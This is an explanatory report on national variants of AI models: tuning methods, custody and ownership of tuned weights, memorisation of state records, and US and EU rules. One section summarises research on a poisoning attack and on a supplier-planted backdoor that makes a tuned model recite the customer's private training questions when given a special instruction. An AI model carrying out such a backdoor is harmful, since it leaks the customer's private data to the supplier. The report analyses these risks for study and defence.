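Continued pretraining also tends to damage the model's existing abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights that produce Tajik sentences also produce English ones and computer code. If the training data contain only Tajik, training does not penalize changes that improve the model's Tajik but worsen its code. Developers therefore mix in data similar to the original training data, so that training also penalizes errors on the old tasks.

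An adapter reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it. After continued pretraining on code, Biderman and colleagues' fully tuned model averaged 54.5% on tests of common sense and science, while the rank-256 LoRA version averaged 61.7%. After continued pretraining on math, the two averages were almost the same. The math data caused the least forgetting and consisted mostly of English sentences, similar to what the model had seen before. Text in an unfamiliar language differs much more from the original data, so it may well cause more forgetting.

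*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both had learned the new task equally well, though LoRA could forget more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still found a substantial loss with ordinary LoRA. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for the old tasks recovered about 4 percentage points.

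Mixing in original data gives the developer of a closed model a continuing role, because the customer doesn't have that data. *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* describes an AWS service that lets customers blend their own text with data Amazon has selected. AWS claims that this significantly reduces forgetting, but gives no figures. Customers can also start from an earlier checkpoint, a version of Nova saved before its training was complete. The resulting model would differ from the finished Nova by all of Nova's later training as well as the customer's, so it would be difficult to store as a small addition to the finished model.

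As another remedy, the Soro developers tried averaging their tuned weights with the original Gemma weights. The result can be stored as an adapter, which is a smaller file than a new full model. If the original is W and the tuned version is W + BA, an average that gives the tuned version a share t is W + tBA, which is the same adapter with its effect scaled down. This works only if the developers average with the exact model they trained from.

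### Storing only the difference

After full fine-tuning, engineers can subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's and store only the difference, D, instead of a second complete model. D has as many entries as W, so storing it uncompressed saves no space, but it compresses well.

*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reduced D to one bit per weight by keeping only a sign that records whether tuning raised or lowered the weight. The method multiplies all the signs in a matrix by a single number, which starts as the average size of the change. A short second step adjusts these multipliers to bring the compressed model's outputs closer to the tuned model's. The method worked on models of up to 70 billion weights with little loss of quality.

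One of their comparisons shows why they didn't turn D into an adapter after training. On a test of school math problems, Llama-2-7B scored 13.6 before tuning, 22.7 after it, and 20.2 with the one-bit version of D. When they approximated D with a rank-16 matrix instead, the best score was 7.1, worse than the base model, and rank 128 reached 17.8. Their low-rank method was simple, but the result suggests that a government or developer that wants a small adapter should choose one before training starts.

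*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) extended the method to several bits per weight, which improved the results but made the file larger. It also found that performance fell quickly when the multiplier moved away from the average that Liu and colleagues had used.

For the trillion-weight model, the possible files compare as follows.

| Stored file | Approximate size | Runs by itself? |
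|---|---|---|
| Fully tuned or merged variant, one byte per weight | 1 TB | Yes |
| D at one bit per weight | 125 GB | No |
| Rank-16 adapter, two bytes per weight | 3.9 GB | No |

The one-bit figure is a minimum, since Liu and colleagues left some parts of the model uncompressed.

A thief who steals only D has a list of changes to a model they don't have, but a thief who already has the base, or an insider at a site that hosts it, needs only D to reconstruct the national variant. Guarding D strictly therefore does little to protect the base model, but it protects whatever the country paid to add. D works only with the version of the base it came from, so someone has to tune again when the developer moves to a new model.

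### Does OpenAI add "new layers"?

The closest thing to a public description of OpenAI's method is still Albergotti's phrase that it "adds new layers" in post-training.

One technique that predates LoRA fits those words exactly. Researchers inserted small extra layers, called adapter layers, between a model's existing ones, so each query has to pass through more steps in sequence. Hu and colleagues found that adapter layers made a medium-sized GPT-2 model 20% to 30% slower when it handled one short input at a time. A company that serves ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people would have little reason to accept that delay when LoRA avoids it.

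LoRA doesn't add layers in this strict sense, because B and A sit beside an existing matrix and their output is added to its output. But people in the industry do use the word for it, as in an AWS blog post that describes LoRA as a kind of "lightweight adapter layers". The Nova Forge announcement uses the term much more loosely, describing supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as "layering modifications on top of models". That could include full fine-tuning, which adds no weights. If AWS uses the word in both ways, a journalist's paraphrase of an OpenAI source could easily mean either.

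Some outside evidence points to LoRA. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide to a service that lets customers tune OpenAI models, states that the service uses LoRA. So tuning OpenAI models with adapters is already commercially routine, at least at Microsoft. An adapter also suits the aim Albergotti's source describes, since making better use of dialect samples the model has already seen should take far less data than teaching it a new language.

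His account does make some methods unlikely. If OpenAI avoids retraining because of the cost, it probably isn't replacing the tokenizer or running continued pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens for each country. An adapter is the most plausible reading, but full fine-tuning on a small dataset would also be cheap compared with training a frontier model. And if OpenAI did train an adapter for the UAE, it could still merge it into the base weights before deployment, particularly if the servers run only that version. We can't tell from the phrase or the low cost whether the UAE's version would be a file of a few gigabytes or another complete model.

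## Who holds the derivative weights, and who has a claim on them?

Under companies' published terms, the developer or its cloud service usually keeps the tuned weights and promises the customer that nobody else will use them. A government can sometimes hold the files itself if it chooses a developer that installs models on customers' machines, as Mistral does. If the training data included state records, the weights may contain parts of those records as well as the developer's technology, which makes the file hard to divide between the government and the developer when the contract ends.

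### What "ownership" can mean

A minister who says that the country owns its model could mean any of five things:

- Legal title is the right to sell the weights, license them, or sue someone who copies them.
- Exclusive use means that no other customer can query the tuned model.
- Physical possession means having the file on machines that one controls.
- Control of the decryption keys means deciding whether anyone can read or run an encrypted file.
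- The power to delete means being able to destroy every copy, including those the other party holds.

Legal title to the weights is the least certain of these, because it is unclear whether copyright protects numbers that a training program computed. Developers therefore rely mostly on contracts and trade secret law. Title does not stop a thief, who needs only the file and the decryption key. It matters in a dispute between the state and the developer, though a developer that sues a government in that government's own courts may not win.

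### When the developer keeps the variant

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard Services Agreement, customers keep the rights to their inputs and own the outputs. They get a limited right to use OpenAI's services but don't own them. The agreement doesn't mention tuned weights. Since it defines "Customer Content" as input and output, the weights most naturally count as part of the services, so OpenAI would own them.

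An older trade-press article, Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*, reported that OpenAI owns the tuned models, while the customer has exclusive access and can delete them. The clause that withholds ownership is still in the terms of January 1, 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' legal documents. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, don't address who owns a tuned model either.

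OpenAI is clearer about exclusive use. It tells business customers that it runs their custom models but that the models are "yours alone to use". In a privacy statement quoted by ConductAtlas, OpenAI also says it never serves a customer's tuned model to others or uses it to train other models.

The customer can delete a tuned model but can't keep it running after OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. Organizations that had never used the platform lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI stopped new training for organizations that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training runs until January 6, 2027.

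Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. For example, it scheduled tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for removal on October 23, 2026. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, though it may give less if it has safety or compliance concerns. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep an old model running. A ministry without such a deal could have half a year to tune a replacement, test it and move its users.

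The closure of the self-serve platform doesn't stop OpenAI from tuning models for governments itself, as it was reportedly doing for the UAE, but it means a new national variant of an OpenAI model would almost certainly depend on a negotiated contract. The standard agreement allows for special terms, since a signed order form overrides the general ones. Without special terms, a government gets the same rights as any other customer.

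### When a cloud keeps it for the customer

Accounts conflict over who ends up with the weights of models built with Amazon's Nova Forge, which lets customers train from early versions of Nova. VentureBeat quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman describing "a proprietary model that was just for you". ITPro's *Want to build your own frontier AI model?* calls Nova "open weight", which would mean anyone could download it. The same article quotes AWS promising customers "exclusive use" of a model hosted on AWS.

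Amazon's documentation supports the narrower promise. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* says that training writes the finished checkpoint to a service-managed storage bucket, which AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* calls "Amazon-owned". AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* says that security controls prevent customers from logging in to the main training machine.

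The customer can use the checkpoint in the bucket for more training or import it into Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* describes another way to run fully tuned versions, which gives more control over the hardware but is also a managed service. AWS's product page, *Amazon Nova Forge*, says customers can host their models on AWS, and AWS's user guide describes no way to export them. The advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group also found no export mechanism in the documentation.

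Customers can keep using their model, but they apparently can't download it. Amazon doesn't explicitly ban downloads, and a large customer might negotiate an exception. The "open weight" label probably comes from confusion with "open training", Garman's phrase for letting customers start from Amazon's checkpoints, which they can do inside AWS without receiving the files.

Customers get some control over the keys. They can have AWS encrypt the training output with their own key, which they must then supply for further training or to import the model into Bedrock. A government that withdrew its key could stop anyone from opening the stored checkpoint again, but it couldn't take the model elsewhere, and AWS's machines have to decrypt the weights whenever they run them.

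AWS's *Amazon Nova customization FAQs* say that customers must contact AWS support to have the files removed from the bucket. The government could achieve almost the same effect without waiting for AWS by destroying the key, but it would also need to deal with any copy it had already imported into Bedrock.

Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex AI handle tuned GPT and Gemini models in broadly the same way, giving the customer a private connection for queries but no file of the complete model. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* allow customers to download tuned models and use them commercially in their own environment. Downloading reveals little when the base is an open model such as Llama or Qwen, but a complete tuned Nova would include Amazon's unpublished weights.

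### A sealed system in the country

A state can also host the machine while the developer controls what happens inside it. Google, for instance, has offered Gemini on servers in customers' own data centers since 2025. OpenAI's models run on GPUs in the UAE, but it is unclear from public accounts who administers those machines.

Contracts for ordinary cloud hardware give an idea of how such an arrangement divides control. AWS rents out equipment called Outposts, which runs AWS services in the customer's building. Under the AWS service terms, Amazon still owns the equipment, and only people AWS has designated or authorized may open, move or repair it, except in an emergency. The equipment may contain tamper sensors, and the customer must let AWS staff in to inspect or remove it. The customer is still responsible for its physical security.

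If a developer used similar terms for a national variant, it would still own the weights and probably hold the keys, while the state would hold the machine. The state could switch off the model but not copy it, as long as the seal worked. The state's guards would have to protect the developer's weights from thieves, even though the seal may be meant to keep out the state itself. A contract can forbid a ministry to open the machine, and a sensor can report that someone did, but neither physically prevents it. Confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory, is meant to provide some of the missing protection.

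### OpenAI's rule for partner countries

In an undated statement on security for its country partnerships, OpenAI promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and says, "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval." It also commits to hardware-backed security, encryption and protection against insiders, and says these measures will grow stronger as its models become more capable.

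"Access" here presumably means access to the weights or to the machines that hold them, not ordinary use, because OpenAI doesn't individually approve everyone who uses ChatGPT. If so, a country could supply the building, the power and the guards, but OpenAI would decide which administrators could reach the model. Approving G42 or a ministry as an organization would not be enough, since the rule covers individuals too.

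The rule doesn't forbid OpenAI from giving a partner the weights, as long as OpenAI approves whoever receives them. OpenAI doesn't explain how it vets people, or what happens if it withdraws its approval or if a local court or security service orders an approved administrator to copy the files. An administrator who lives in the country might have little choice but to obey, and OpenAI might never find out.

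OpenAI also promises to evaluate the risks before each deployment of a new model, and warns that some advanced models may be too risky for certain deployment environments. A country that insists on local hosting might therefore have to wait for the newest model or do without it. The statement doesn't mention tuned versions, but they should be covered too, because OpenAI applies its security framework to every deployment of its models.

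### When the partner holds the files

Mistral's Forge can give the customer much more control. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that training can take place on Mistral's own clusters or entirely inside the customer's data centers. Customers who use their own GPUs pay Mistral a license fee for the platform but nothing for computing. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, said that in this case the company sees none of the customer's data.

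For an additional fee, Mistral also offers to send researchers to work alongside the customer's team. A government that accepted would have to limit what those researchers could see, or Salamanca's assurance would no longer hold.

Mistral AI says the finished models can run on the customer's premises, in a private cloud or on a device. Its public description doesn't cover who legally owns them. It is also not known whether Singapore's two agencies trained their models on their own machines.

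How much Mistral exposes depends on the base model. It released Mistral Small 4 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and modify the weights, so a state that tunes it has no secret Mistral weights to leak. If the base model were unpublished, the state would hold everything a thief would want.

Fujitsu built Takane on Cohere's models and sells it to organizations such as government agencies and banks. According to Fujitsu's *Takane*, customers can run the model in private environments and tune it on their own data. A ministry's version could then combine Cohere's general model, Fujitsu's Japanese training and the ministry's records, and all three would be in one file if the engineers merged them.

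Fujitsu doesn't publicly explain who owns the weights, who holds the keys, or whether a customer's administrators can copy the weights. So "private environment" could mean ordinary files on a ministry's server or something closer to a sealed system. The table's entries for both Forge and Takane are based on the assumption that the weights are ordinary files.

| Arrangement | Legal title | Exclusive use | Possession | Keys | Deletion |
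|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tunes and hosts the model | Probably OpenAI | Customer | OpenAI | OpenAI, in practice | Customer can delete; OpenAI can retire the base model |
| Nova Forge | Unclear | Customer | AWS | Customer can supply one, which AWS uses to run the model | AWS on request; customer can destroy its key |
| Sealed system, on terms like those for Outposts | Developer | Depends on the contract | State has the machine, developer controls access to it | Probably the developer | Developer, if it can still reach the machine |
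| Forge or Takane as files on the state's servers | Not public | State, unless the contract allows reuse | State | Probably the state | State |

### State records inside the weights

Besides picking up a language or a style, models sometimes memorize passages from their training data and repeat them when given the right prompt. By the earlier estimate, even a small adapter could hold far more text than most fine-tuning datasets contain.

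In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), Furukawa and Oprea measured how much of the tuning data an outsider could recover by querying a tuned model. They tuned open models on about 5,000 math and coding problems. After ordinary training, they recovered 2.38% of the questions almost word for word from one model and 1.90% from another. If the questions had been letters to a tax office, they would have recovered about one letter in fifty.

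They then tested whether one hostile contributor could make the leak worse. The contributor submitted a normal question and answer, followed by a second exchange in which a user asks for a question on that topic and the model repeats the original question. This teaches the model to recite questions, including other people's. With only 50 poisoned examples, the recovery rates rose to 8.84% and 5.85%. The best filter they tried missed most of the poisoned examples.

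A ministry would face this risk if it trained on conversations with the public, or on files from many agencies. Estonia has avoided it for its schools by barring training on student data. The rates might be quite different for official records, which contain more names and case numbers than math problems do.

Furukawa and Oprea's attacker saw only the model's answers, but someone who held the weights could do more. Furukawa and Oprea describe earlier work that improved extraction by comparing the probabilities that the tuned and base models assign to each token. A thief or insider with both sets of weights could make that comparison without anyone noticing the queries.

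The company that supplies the base model can also prepare it to reveal a customer's data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed this with four open models of 3 to 32 billion weights. The supplier first trains the model to follow a special instruction to repeat, word for word, a question from its training data that begins with a given word, or to refuse if there is no such question. The customer then tunes the model on private data. When the supplier later sends the instruction to the tuned model, it repeats the customer's questions.

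In the most successful realistic test, Zhang and colleagues recovered 76.3% of 5,000 private questions in full, and 94.9% when they knew which words the questions began with. The customer would be unlikely to notice the preparation from ordinary tests, because it barely changed the models' general performance. The largest model, for example, scored 79.6% on a broad test of knowledge without the preparation and 79.9% with it.

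Those are the best results, and other data may leak much less. Furukawa and Oprea tried the same method on their math and coding problems and recovered less than they did with their own attack. The method also depends on a setting that trains the model to predict the customer's questions as well as the answers. Several popular tools enable this setting by default, but engineers can turn it off, except in continued pretraining, where the model learns to predict all of the text.

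OpenAI would gain nothing from this attack if it tuned the model itself, because it would already have the data. The attack matters more when a state trains on its own machines to keep its records from the developer. If the state then puts the tuned model behind a public chatbot, the developer can query it like anyone else. There is no public evidence that any company has used the attack this way, but a promise that the developer never sees the data during training doesn't rule it out.

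### Who may use a model trained on restricted files?

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue in *Position* that someone should get access to a tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document it was trained on. Filters and privacy-preserving training reduce leaks, but in their view neither can guarantee that a secret stays out of the answers. The model might paraphrase a restricted policy, and a filter that looks for matching text would miss that.

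Suppose 2,000 people at the labor ministry may read its internal guidance, 300 of them may also read inspection reports, and 20 may also read whistleblower complaints. A model trained on all three collections could serve only those 20. A model for the whole staff would have to leave out the reports and complaints, and a public chatbot could use only public documents. Bhatt and colleagues describe a method for finding useful combinations of documents and users, and Microsoft has built that method into a commercial product.

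Their rule is cautious, and some governments will accept a small risk of leaks for a more useful assistant. But the rule also complicates custody, because an engineer who can copy the weights has at least as much access as someone who can query them. By the same logic, the developer's engineers and the data center's administrators would need clearance for all the state records used in training. OpenAI's rule already requires them to have OpenAI's approval, so a few people might need to satisfy both governments and the company.

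OpenAI's standard agreement also bars customers from submitting information that needs a government license for release or export, which would exclude some technical data on weapons unless the parties agreed otherwise.

### When a model itself counts as personal data

In the European Union, the weights themselves can become regulated data if the model has memorized personal data. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the Board answered that authorities must judge each model separately.

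For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from it must be insignificant. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else could reasonably be expected to use. A model designed to give out information about the people in its training data can't count as anonymous.

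Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different position in July 2024, arguing that a language model contains only statistical relations between fragments of words, so storing one is not storing personal data. In its view, the law applies to a system's inputs and outputs. The Board's tests could lead to the same result for a particular model, but the Board rejects it as a general rule.

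Suppose an Estonian court trained a variant on judgments that name witnesses. If ordinary queries could recover even 2% of the text, it would be hard to call the likelihood of extraction insignificant. Each organization that stored the weights would then need a legal basis for handling the witnesses' data, and sending a copy to a server in the United States would count as exporting that data. A witness could also ask to have their data erased.

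The Opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. An authority may order the developer to erase the model itself if lesser measures would not work and erasure is proportionate. For a merged variant, that would mean deleting the copy of the developer's general model along with the witnesses' names.

These rules protect only information about people, so a state that trained a model on defense plans or geological surveys would have to rely on secrecy law and its contract. Countries outside the EU have their own privacy rules.

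### The end of the contract

Suppose a labor ministry paid a developer to tune a model on 50,000 complaint letters, and the contract has ended. The ministry wants its letters removed, and the developer wants to be sure nobody else has a copy of its base model.

Under OpenAI's standard agreement, the customer's right to use the service ends at once, and OpenAI deletes Customer Content within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep something or the customer has agreed otherwise. The uploaded letters may not count as Customer Content, because OpenAI lists fine-tuning files separately from inputs elsewhere in its terms. OpenAI says in the privacy statement quoted earlier that it keeps those files until the customer deletes them, so the ministry would be wise to delete them before the account closes.

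None of these provisions clearly covers the tuned weights. OpenAI could delete every letter and still have a model from which someone could extract some of the letters. It has promised not to serve that model to anyone else, but the promise doesn't oblige it to destroy the model. A government that wants the weights deleted should put that in the order form.

The positions reverse if the ministry holds the files. When OpenAI supplies software for a customer's own machines, its terms require the customer to delete all copies when the agreement ends. A contract for weights would probably contain a similar clause, but the developer would have to take the ministry's word that it had deleted every copy, because nobody can prove that a copy doesn't exist. Backups and intermediate versions saved during training are easy to overlook.

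Without the original model, the ministry can't split a merged variant to return the developer's part and keep its own. The developer can subtract the original, but the remaining change combines the effects of all 50,000 letters, and no simple calculation will remove the effect of one letter or one person.

Researchers have proposed ways to make models "unlearn" particular examples, but no generally accepted test can prove that nothing remains. The reliable method is to delete the variant and tune the base model again without the disputed letters. That works only if the base model is still available, and the developer may have retired it.

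In practice, the two sides can either delete the merged variant, which destroys what the ministry paid for, or let one side keep a file containing something that belongs to the other.

An adapter makes the separation much easier, because the developer keeps the base model and the ministry keeps or destroys the adapter. If the ministry destroys it, the developer is left with the original base model, which has no trace of the letters. If the ministry keeps the adapter, the developer loses little, because the adapter can't run without the base model. The ministry would then have no working assistant until it signed a new contract for the same base model.

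The ministry could also train a separate adapter for each sensitive collection, one for inspection reports and another for complaints. It could then give each group of officials only the adapters they are cleared to use. If a court ordered the ministry to remove one complaint, it would have to retrain only the complaints adapter.

The adapter may contain memorized letters, so it could count as personal data even though the base model does not. While the model is running, the adapter and the base are in the same machine's memory, and whoever controls that machine may be able to copy both. If engineers merge the adapter into the base model to make it faster, the two are no longer separate. A government that chooses an adapter to keep them separate would need a contract that forbids merging, or at least requires the developer to delete merged copies and confirm the deletion.

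## What do export controls and AI law say about a derivative?

Since November 2026, no published US rule has required a license to send a closed model's weights abroad, tuned or not, simply because the model is powerful. A developer may still need a license for the chips that run the model, and the US Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. European Union law covers who has to document a model. That remains the developer's job unless somebody else modifies the model using more than about a third of the computation that went into training it.

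### Closed weights as a controlled item

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of items that need an export license. Each has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

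A client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, explains that the category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The license requirement applied to every country, with some exceptions. BIS chose the 10^26 threshold because the amount of computation is a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a trillion-weight model would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

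The rule exempted models with published weights. It treated closed models made from them more leniently than other closed models, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes. A closed model made from an open one came under control only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. Training a trillion-weight open model on 50 million tokens of a ministry's examples takes about 3 × 10^20 operations, less than one eighty-thousandth of 2.5 × 10^25. A state could therefore tune an open model and keep the result secret without coming near the limit.

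That allowance did not extend to variants of closed models. A merged or fully tuned variant of a base model that had passed 10^26 operations would presumably have needed a license, however light the tuning, because it contained the results of the earlier training. An adapter by itself is harder to classify, because it isn't a complete model and takes very little computation to train.

BIS anticipated arrangements that resemble a national variant. It added a "red flag" for companies that provide computing services to help train a 4E091 model for an organization based in certain foreign countries. A red flag is a warning sign that an exporter has to resolve before going ahead.

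### A withdrawal that took eighteen months

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it.

The rule remained law, however. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, shows that a year later Commerce had only announced that it intended to repeal the rule. Commerce told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed the formal repeal process. For those eighteen months, a developer that sent controlled weights abroad without a license was relying on a promise not to enforce the rule. OpenAI, for instance, was offering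 GPT-5.2 on GPUs in the UAE by August 2026. If that model was above the threshold, OpenAI would formally have needed a license or an exception.

BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in a new chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new data center controls cover chips, servers and associated software and technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) does not list 4E091 among the covered items.

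### Chips and letters

The November rule matters to a country that wants to run a national variant at home, because it would need advanced chips to do so. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS restored earlier license requirements for advanced chips sent to three groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

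In those five countries, chips don't need this license if the recipient has a US headquarters or a US parent company and the supplier reports to BIS every month. So a US developer could equip its own data center in Singapore without a license, while Singapore's home security agency, HTX, would need one for new chips in its own building. This favors keeping a variant at a site that an American company runs.

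A state data center may also need a US license to serve some of its other customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a license is required if the center provides more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule covers equipment already installed, so a center that hosts a national variant could need a license if it rents its spare capacity to a Chinese company.

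Commerce can also control a particular model without a general rule. On June 12, 2026, it sent a letter requiring Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or releasing them to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 he lifted it for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

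The episode lasted only 18 days, but it gives governments a practical reason to want weights in their own country. A ministry that used a tuned Fable through Anthropic's servers would have lost access to it overnight. A copy on the ministry's own machines could have kept running, although the ministry might have needed a license to move it. It is not clear whether a letter naming "Fable" would cover a tuned version under another name. It probably would if the file were a merged variant, since anyone who received the file would have Fable's capabilities.

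The letter's legal basis is open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify such an item. Commerce also relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, to justify a requirement that covered every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Mayer Brown accepts, though, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason for concern.

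### Sending weights, giving access and answering queries

US export law treats copying a model's weights to another country differently from using the model to answer questions over the internet, and a national version can involve both.

Sending weights out of the United States is an export. Sending them from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing them to someone else within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Cyber Security News lists all three among the acts the June directive covered. If a state company receives a variant and later copies it to a contractor in a neighboring country, the company is the reexporter and has to check whether US law requires a license.

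Giving a foreign person access to the weights can count as an export, known as a deemed export, even if the file stays in California. This could happen if engineers from a state company joined the tuning team in the developer's office and could open the checkpoints, or if the developer's own foreign employees could open them. Whether an export, deemed or otherwise, needs a license depends on whether the item is controlled. Now that the Diffusion Rule is gone, closed weights generally aren't controlled unless a letter or another restriction applies.

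Under long-standing US regulations, storing properly encrypted technology abroad is not an export if only the intended recipient can decrypt it and the storage is not in an embargoed country. An encrypted backup of a variant might qualify, but a working copy is more doubtful because the machine has to decrypt it. Giving a foreign administrator the key can itself count as an export of the weights.

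Answering queries from abroad has traditionally not counted as an export. Mayer Brown cite opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Industry has relied widely on these opinions. The June letter departed from them by treating API access as a controlled release. WilmerHale point out that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS clear authority over remote access, had not become law when the November rule came out.

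The November rule doesn't settle the status of queries either. It regulates who may rent large amounts of computing power on advanced chips, but a clerk who queries a chatbot only receives an answer and doesn't control the chips. Under BIS's older view, a ministry could query its own tuned model on US servers without anyone needing a license. After June 2026, the developer can't be sure that view will hold for its strongest models.

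### The American SI Exports Program

While BIS restricts exports, another part of Commerce promotes them through the American AI Exports Program, which lets groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of American AI. The administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence" and has renamed the program the American SI Exports Program. The program appears to have backed Chile's memorandum with OpenAI.

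Mondaq lists five layers that a standing group, called a pre-set consortium, must be able to supply: hardware, data pipelines and labeling systems, AI models and systems, security measures, and applications for fields such as education. Each proposal must name a target country or region, identify the foreign competition there and explain how the offer would serve US interests. The hardware should normally be at least 51% American by value. Foreign companies may take part unless they are located in or controlled from a country of concern, which currently means China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

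The Commerce Secretary selects the consortia after consulting the Secretaries of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The security criteria include export control compliance, end use, cybersecurity design and conformity with standards. Members of a chosen consortium get help from US diplomats, priority referrals for federal financing and faster reviews of license applications, but they still have to apply for any license they need.

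Commerce named the first 33 consortia on November 16, 2026. One belongs to the software company Salesforce, whose package runs AI agents on its own xGen models and on other developers' models (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From November 30, companies could also apply as on-demand consortia for single deals. Under the department's plan, these consortia need to supply only the layers that their deal requires (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*). That would suit a country that already has a data center and wants only a tuned model.

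Neither the five layers nor the selection criteria mention tuned versions. "AI models and systems" is broad enough to include them, and "data pipelines" could include preparing a country's records for training. But the program's public terms don't specify whether a buyer may receive weights, whether approval of a package extends to later derivatives of its models, or who must protect a tuned version after delivery. Reviewers could ask these questions under the cybersecurity criterion.

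### When does a modifier become a provider in the EU?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

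European Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat anyone who modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider's documentation need only cover the modification, including any new training data.

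A modifier may not know how much computation the developer used, particularly if the model is closed. If they can't reasonably find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

Suppose the original is a trillion-weight model trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. One third of that is 4 × 10^25. The table shows what happens if a state company trains all the weights further.

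| Further training, as a share of the original | Operations | Approximate tokens | Original computation known | Original computation unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 × 10^24 | 200 billion | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5% | 6 × 10^24 | 1 trillion | Not a provider | Provider |
| 40% | 4.8 × 10^25 | 8 trillion | Provider | Provider |

The state company stays outside the provider rules if it tunes the model with 1% of the original computation, but falls under them if it continues pretraining with 40%. Most national variants would use well under 1%. The ministry's 50 million tokens of examples, for instance, would use 0.00025%. Reaching 40% would take 8 trillion tokens of text, which few national languages are likely to have.

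In the 5% row, the company's legal position depends on whether the developer discloses one figure. Liquid AI used about as many tokens as in this row to expand its model's vocabulary, so a state that wanted a new tokenizer could be in this position and should ask for the figure in the contract.

The one-third measure applies when another organization modifies the model. If the original provider trains the model further, or someone does so on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model's life cycle. OpenAI would therefore remain responsible for an Estonian version it tuned itself, whether the tuning used 1% or 40% of the original training compute.

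The one-third figure is also only indicative. Light tuning can remove a model's safeguards, which might greatly change its systemic risk while using almost no computation. The general test could arguably cover that case, but a state company that relied on the figure would have good reason to think it was not a provider.

### One variant under both regimes

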